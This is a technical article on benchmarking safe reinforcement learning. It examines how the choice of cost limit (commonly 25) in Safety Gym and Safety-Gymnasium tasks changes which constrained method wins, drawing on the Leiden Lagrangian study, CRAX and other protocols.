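To identify a constrained task, a paper needs to state:

- the full task name, with its suffix, and the version of the package that supplied it;
- the physics engine and its version, including any layer such as mujoco-py;
- every change to the robot, observations, cameras or layout, including how often the layout changes;
- the reward and cost formulas, with any threshold given as a number;
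- the episode length, the rule for ending episodes early, and the cost limit, including whether it applies to a discounted total.

A paper can specify most of the ant task in one sentence: "We used SafetyAntVelocity-v1 from safety-gymnasium 1.2.0, with a cost of 1 for each step above 2.6222 metres per second, episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and a limit of 25 on the undiscounted total cost." Adding the MuJoCo version would complete the description.

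Authors could also publish a short test file with a fixed seed, a list of actions and the resulting observations, rewards and costs. Anyone who installed the task could replay the actions and compare the results before training. Small numerical differences between machines would be harmless, but a changed threshold, a graded hazard cost or missing contact forces could show up within seconds if the actions were chosen to expose them.

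## Cost limits across papers and their effect on which method wins

Most papers in this field set the cost limit at 25, but the number did not come from the tasks. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to report costs without a limit because they saw the limit as the system designer's choice. In their own 2019 experiments, they set it to 25 for every constrained run and gave no reason. The number did not come from the 2017 CPO experiments either, which used limits of 10 or less.

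The same cost limit is much stricter on some tasks than on others. To meet it, an agent must incur 55% less cost than OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO on PointGoal1 and 84% less on PointGoal2. *CRAX* keeps the limit at 25 for episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, so if each unsafe step costs 1, the permitted share of unsafe steps varies tenfold.

### Eight published protocols

A few papers test more than one cost limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses three per task for agents that learn from recorded data. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University, 2025) first used only a limit of 25, and its March 2026 revision added a second limit for each task.

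The table compares these protocols with six others. The eight studies cover several libraries and simulators and describe their methods in enough detail to compare. Because they are not a random sample and lean towards benchmarks and studies of the Lagrange multiplier, the table shows how much protocols can differ, but not how common each choice is.

| Study | Tasks | Cost limit | Training steps | Seeds | Ranking rule |
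|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | 18 in Safety Gym | 25 | 10 million (Doggo: 100 million) | 3 | Methods within the limit first, then return and cost rate |
| Stooke and colleagues, 2020 | 4 in Safety Gym | 25, 50 or 200, depending on the task | 40 million on DoggoButton1 | 4 per setting | Final return against total violations in training |
| Gronauer, 2022 | CarReach in Bullet-Safety-Gym | 10 | 32 million | 4 | Highest return within the limit |
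| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium | 25 | 10 million | "over 3" | Average return divided by average cost |
| Spoor and colleagues, revised 2026 | 8 in Safety-Gymnasium | 10 and 25, or 25 and 400 | 35 million | 10 | Highest return within the limit |
| Zhang and colleagues (ADRC), 2026 | CarPush, CarButton and others | 25 | 4 million | 5 | Return, and average cost over training |
| Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026 | 38 with recorded data | 3 per task | None in the simulator | 3 | Highest average reward if the average cost is within the limit |
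| *CRAX*, 2026 | 8, at 3 levels each | 25 | 500 million | 10 | Highest reward with a cost below 25 |

Even among the studies that use 25, the length of training varies by a factor of 125, and the ranking rules can favour different methods. CRAX's developers rank methods by their final scores, which gives P3O the most wins. They also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training:

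overshoot = average over training of max(0, J_C − d) / d

An overshoot of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. P3O had the highest overshoot on nearly every easiest-level task where any of the four methods broke the limit, and its overshoot on Humanoid Velocity was more than 1. A rule like Stooke's, which adds up violations over training, would penalize P3O for this.

Testing several limits helps less if a paper averages the results over them. In Brahmanage and Kumar's results for PointGoal1, which are averaged over three limits, a method called CDT has the highest normalised reward, 0.69. Its cost averages 1.12 times the limit, so it counts as unsafe, and Brahmanage and Kumar's method wins with a reward of 0.56. CDT may have met one or two of the three limits and won there, but the average doesn't show whether it did.

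### Curves of return against cost

To study how the cost limit affects results, Spoor and colleagues first removed it. They trained PPO in OmniSafe with the multiplier λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, on four navigation and four velocity tasks, with ten seeds per value. Plotting the average return and cost for each λ and smoothing the points gives a curve that shows roughly how much return an agent can get at each level of cost.

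Those curves took 2,000 runs. Another 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ at two limits per task: a fixed value read off the curve, the basic update, and a PID rule, which also reacts to the current violation. All 2,480 runs together took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer.

The slope of the curve is the extra return gained from permitting one more unit of cost. Tightening the limit slightly reduces return a lot where the curve is steep, which makes the limit restrictive there, but only a little where the curve is flat. An agent that maximises J_R − λJ_C gains from extra cost as long as each unit adds more than λ to the return, so ideally it stops where the slope equals λ. The printed λ values in this study don't equal the slope, because the team rescaled the gradients.

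In the Walker2d velocity task, return rises steeply with cost at low costs and much more slowly at higher ones. A fixed multiplier gave a return of 2,669 at a cost of 3, and the basic update gave 3,128 at a cost of 23 and 3,400 at a cost of 382. Return rises by about 23 per unit of cost between the first two points and by less than 1 between the last two.

The curves vary in shape by task. On PointCircle1, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. On PointButton1, the slope is fairly constant. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

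Hopper's curve can't be the best achievable one. The limit applies to average cost, so a program could pick randomly between two trained policies at the start of each episode and reach any point on the straight line between them. The best achievable curve can't fall below that line, so it can't get steeper as the limit loosens. In the Leiden results, one Hopper policy earns 1,683 at a cost of 24.5 and another earns 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the second in 82% of episodes would earn about 1,927 at an average cost of 358. The basic update earned 1,683 at that cost, so training fell well short of what was possible.

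Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes a curve ten times as steep without changing the task. Spoor's group found that the velocity tasks generally have steeper curves, which they explain by differences in scale, and concluded that these tasks are more restrictive. Relative changes suggest otherwise. Loosening the limit on PointGoal1 from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return of the basic update, while going from a cost of 3 to 382 on Walker2d raised the return by only 27%.

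### Winners that change with the limit

The Leiden group calls a method best if it has the highest return of the methods that stay within the cost limit. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier is best at a limit of 10 and PID is best at 25. On PointGoal1, no method meets the limit of 25, although the basic update exceeds it by only half a unit. The table lists return, then cost, for the velocity tasks.

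| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Basic update | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Basic update |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Basic update |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410.2 | 3,400 / 381.7 | 4,089 / 417.8 | Basic update |
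| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 283.8 | 2,940 / 315.4 | 3,366 / 387.0 | Fixed λ |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 | Basic update |

The winner changes with the cost limit on three of the four tasks, but seed noise could explain much of this. At the limit of 400, PID leads the basic update on Hopper by 31, while both returns vary by about 150. On HalfCheetah, the winning return is 4,089 ± 1,972 and PID's is 3,366 ± 818. On Ant, the basic update has 2,727 ± 1,055 and PID has 2,204 ± 4,392. A new set of ten seeds could easily reverse any of these results. The table is stronger evidence against choosing an update rule from results at a single limit than for using any particular rule at loose limits.

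Testing a second cost limit also revealed failures that testing only one would have missed. Any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets 400, so loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable return. Yet on Ant, both automatic methods had lower returns at 400 than at 25, and PID's return fell by about a third, which suggests a problem in training.

The fixed multiplier values chosen for a cost limit of 25 produced costs below 7 on PointCircle1 and all four velocity tasks, which left most of the budget unused. According to the paper, such misses are partly due to smoothing. The fixed multiplier's low return at 25 is therefore weak evidence of how well a correctly chosen value would do.

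That value is hard to choose because it depends on both the task and the limit. The next table gives the λ values the team read off its curves and the limits it recommends for future studies.

| Task | λ at the tighter limit | λ at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 4.67 | 2.31 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 7.95 | 4.33 | 50, 150 |
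| PointPush1 | 2.24 | 0.73 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | 5, 400 |

The navigation tasks use cost limits of 10 (tighter) and 25 (looser), and the velocity tasks use 25 (tighter) and 400 (looser). At a limit of 25, the values of λ range from 0.73 to 4.33, even after rescaling meant to give λ the same meaning on every task.

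The team recommends limits in both the steep and the flat parts of each curve. None of the 17 recommended limits is 25, and the team compared the update rules at only five of them. It based the other 12 on the shape of the curves, so nobody yet knows which rule wins at those limits.

The main limitations the authors acknowledge are that they tested only one PID setting and used PPO for nearly all of their runs. A small trial of soft actor-critic on PointCircle1, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, gave a differently shaped curve and a worse trade-off than PPO. The recommended limits may therefore not separate steep from flat regions for other algorithms.

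The PID setting probably matters more for the comparison. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001 and the derivative gain was zero, so a violation of 100 added only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke's group had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. The integral term was also slow. With a steady excess of 25, raising λ from its starting value of 1 to the 2.31 needed on PointGoal1 takes about 520 updates, or 10 million of the 35 million training steps. The basic update, with a learning rate of 0.035, would need two plain gradient steps or about 38 with Adam. Because the PID controller tested was so slow, these results can't show how a more responsive one would rank at each limit.

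### Limits that do not bind

A cost limit tests a safe method only if an agent trained without constraints would exceed it. In *CRAX*, unconstrained PPO already stays under a limit of 25 on the easiest level of Humanoid Height, with a cost of 20.2, and on the easiest and second levels of Walker Pathway, with costs of 15.0 and 21.8.

These three cases account for unconstrained PPO's only two wins in CRAX's ranking and one of P3O's eight. The cost limit didn't require safe methods to sacrifice any reward in these cases, so PPO's wins could mislead a reader into thinking that safe methods sacrifice too much.

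They also offer an unplanned check on the benchmark. CRAX starts λ at zero, and the developers report that no method exceeded the limit on either of the two easiest-level tasks during training. If so, λ should have stayed at or near zero in PPO-Lagrangian and in PPO with a PID multiplier, and both should have behaved like plain PPO. Their results differ widely:

| Method | Humanoid Height, reward / cost | Walker Pathway, reward / cost |
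|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 5,230 / 20.2 | 8,262 / 15.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,793 / 6.4 | 8,974 / 16.6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 3,717 / 7.6 | 4,633 / 12.6 |

Seed noise could explain the difference, although intervals of ±30%, which are typical for Walker Pathway, would just fail to overlap around 4,633 and 8,974. Individual runs may also have briefly exceeded the limit and raised λ, even if the average did not, or the programs may differ in some other way. Whatever the cause, methods that should be nearly identical differ by almost a factor of two, so a gap of that size on these tasks isn't evidence of better constraint handling.

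Whether a cost limit restricts an agent can depend on the algorithm used to train it. Without constraints, soft actor-critic exceeds the limit of 25 on Humanoid Height. PPO does not, though a better version of it might. A low cost for one unconstrained agent therefore shows that the limit doesn't restrict that agent, but the best possible policy might still exceed it.

### CRAX at limits of 15, 25 and 35

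CRAX also tests PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to each limit, and tightening from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening from 25 to 35 increased it. A well-trained agent should show this pattern, because the curve of best achievable reward against the limit never steepens as the limit loosens. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was only 6.4, so all three limits should give the same result.

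Because the developers varied the limit for only one method, the experiment can't show a change of winner. Their main results suggest where one could occur. Unconstrained PPO and PPO with cost subtracted from reward don't use the limit in training, so their scores stay the same whatever the limit is. On the easiest level of Point Circle, the rewards and costs at a limit of 25 were:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
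|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 127.0 | 45.0 |
| CRPO | 114.5 | 24.7 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 103.8 | 11.9 |
| P3O | 96.7 | 29.0 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 90.5 | 21.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.9 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 88.7 | 32.5 |

CRPO wins at a cost limit of 25. At 50, unconstrained PPO would meet the limit with the highest reward in the table, so a safe method would have to earn more than PPO to win. At 15, PPO with cost subtracted from reward would still meet the limit, with a reward of 103.8. P3O, FOCOPS and the two methods with a multiplier earned less than that even at 25, so they are unlikely to win under a tighter limit. Whether CRPO would still win at 15 depends on how much reward it loses.

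### One standard limit or several

If two papers use the same task version and the same cost limit, such as 25, readers can at least set their scores side by side. A shared limit also lets groups with little computing power train each method at one limit instead of several. It makes selective reporting harder too, because researchers who choose their own limit can try several and publish only the one at which their method wins.

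When a paper tests only one cost limit, a method can look good because it suits that limit. Defaults that developers have tuned for years at a limit of 25 may work poorly at 10 or 100. The Leiden group's findings changed when it added limits. In the first version, with four navigation tasks and a limit of 25, the basic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. In the revision, with eight tasks and two limits each, no method was consistently best. The change of tasks may explain some of this, but on the navigation tasks alone, different methods now win at different limits.

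Some conclusions hold across cost limits. Stooke and colleagues trained the Doggo robot on DoggoButton1 at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillations in cost at all four. They plotted individual runs, so the evidence at any one limit is weak, but the consistent pattern is more convincing than a single test at 200 would be.

Testing methods at several cost limits need not take a great deal of computing. In the Leiden study, comparing the three update rules at one extra limit took 240 runs, about a tenth of the total. Most of the computing went into the curves, which other groups can reuse if they keep the same tasks and a similar learner. Adding limits of 15 and 35 to CRAX's two-week evaluation would take roughly three more weeks, since two of its eight methods ignore the limit and wouldn't need retraining. The agents in Brahmanage and Kumar's main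 comparison can adapt to different cost budgets, so testing them at another limit requires only more evaluation.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the limit of 25 for continuity and add one tighter and one looser limit, both fixed before training begins. Papers would then report results for each limit separately, along with the cost of an unconstrained agent on the same task. Under the Leiden recommendations, the three limits on PointGoal1 would be 15, 25 and 40. Unconstrained PPO exceeds all three in OmniSafe's results, so each limit would constrain the agent.
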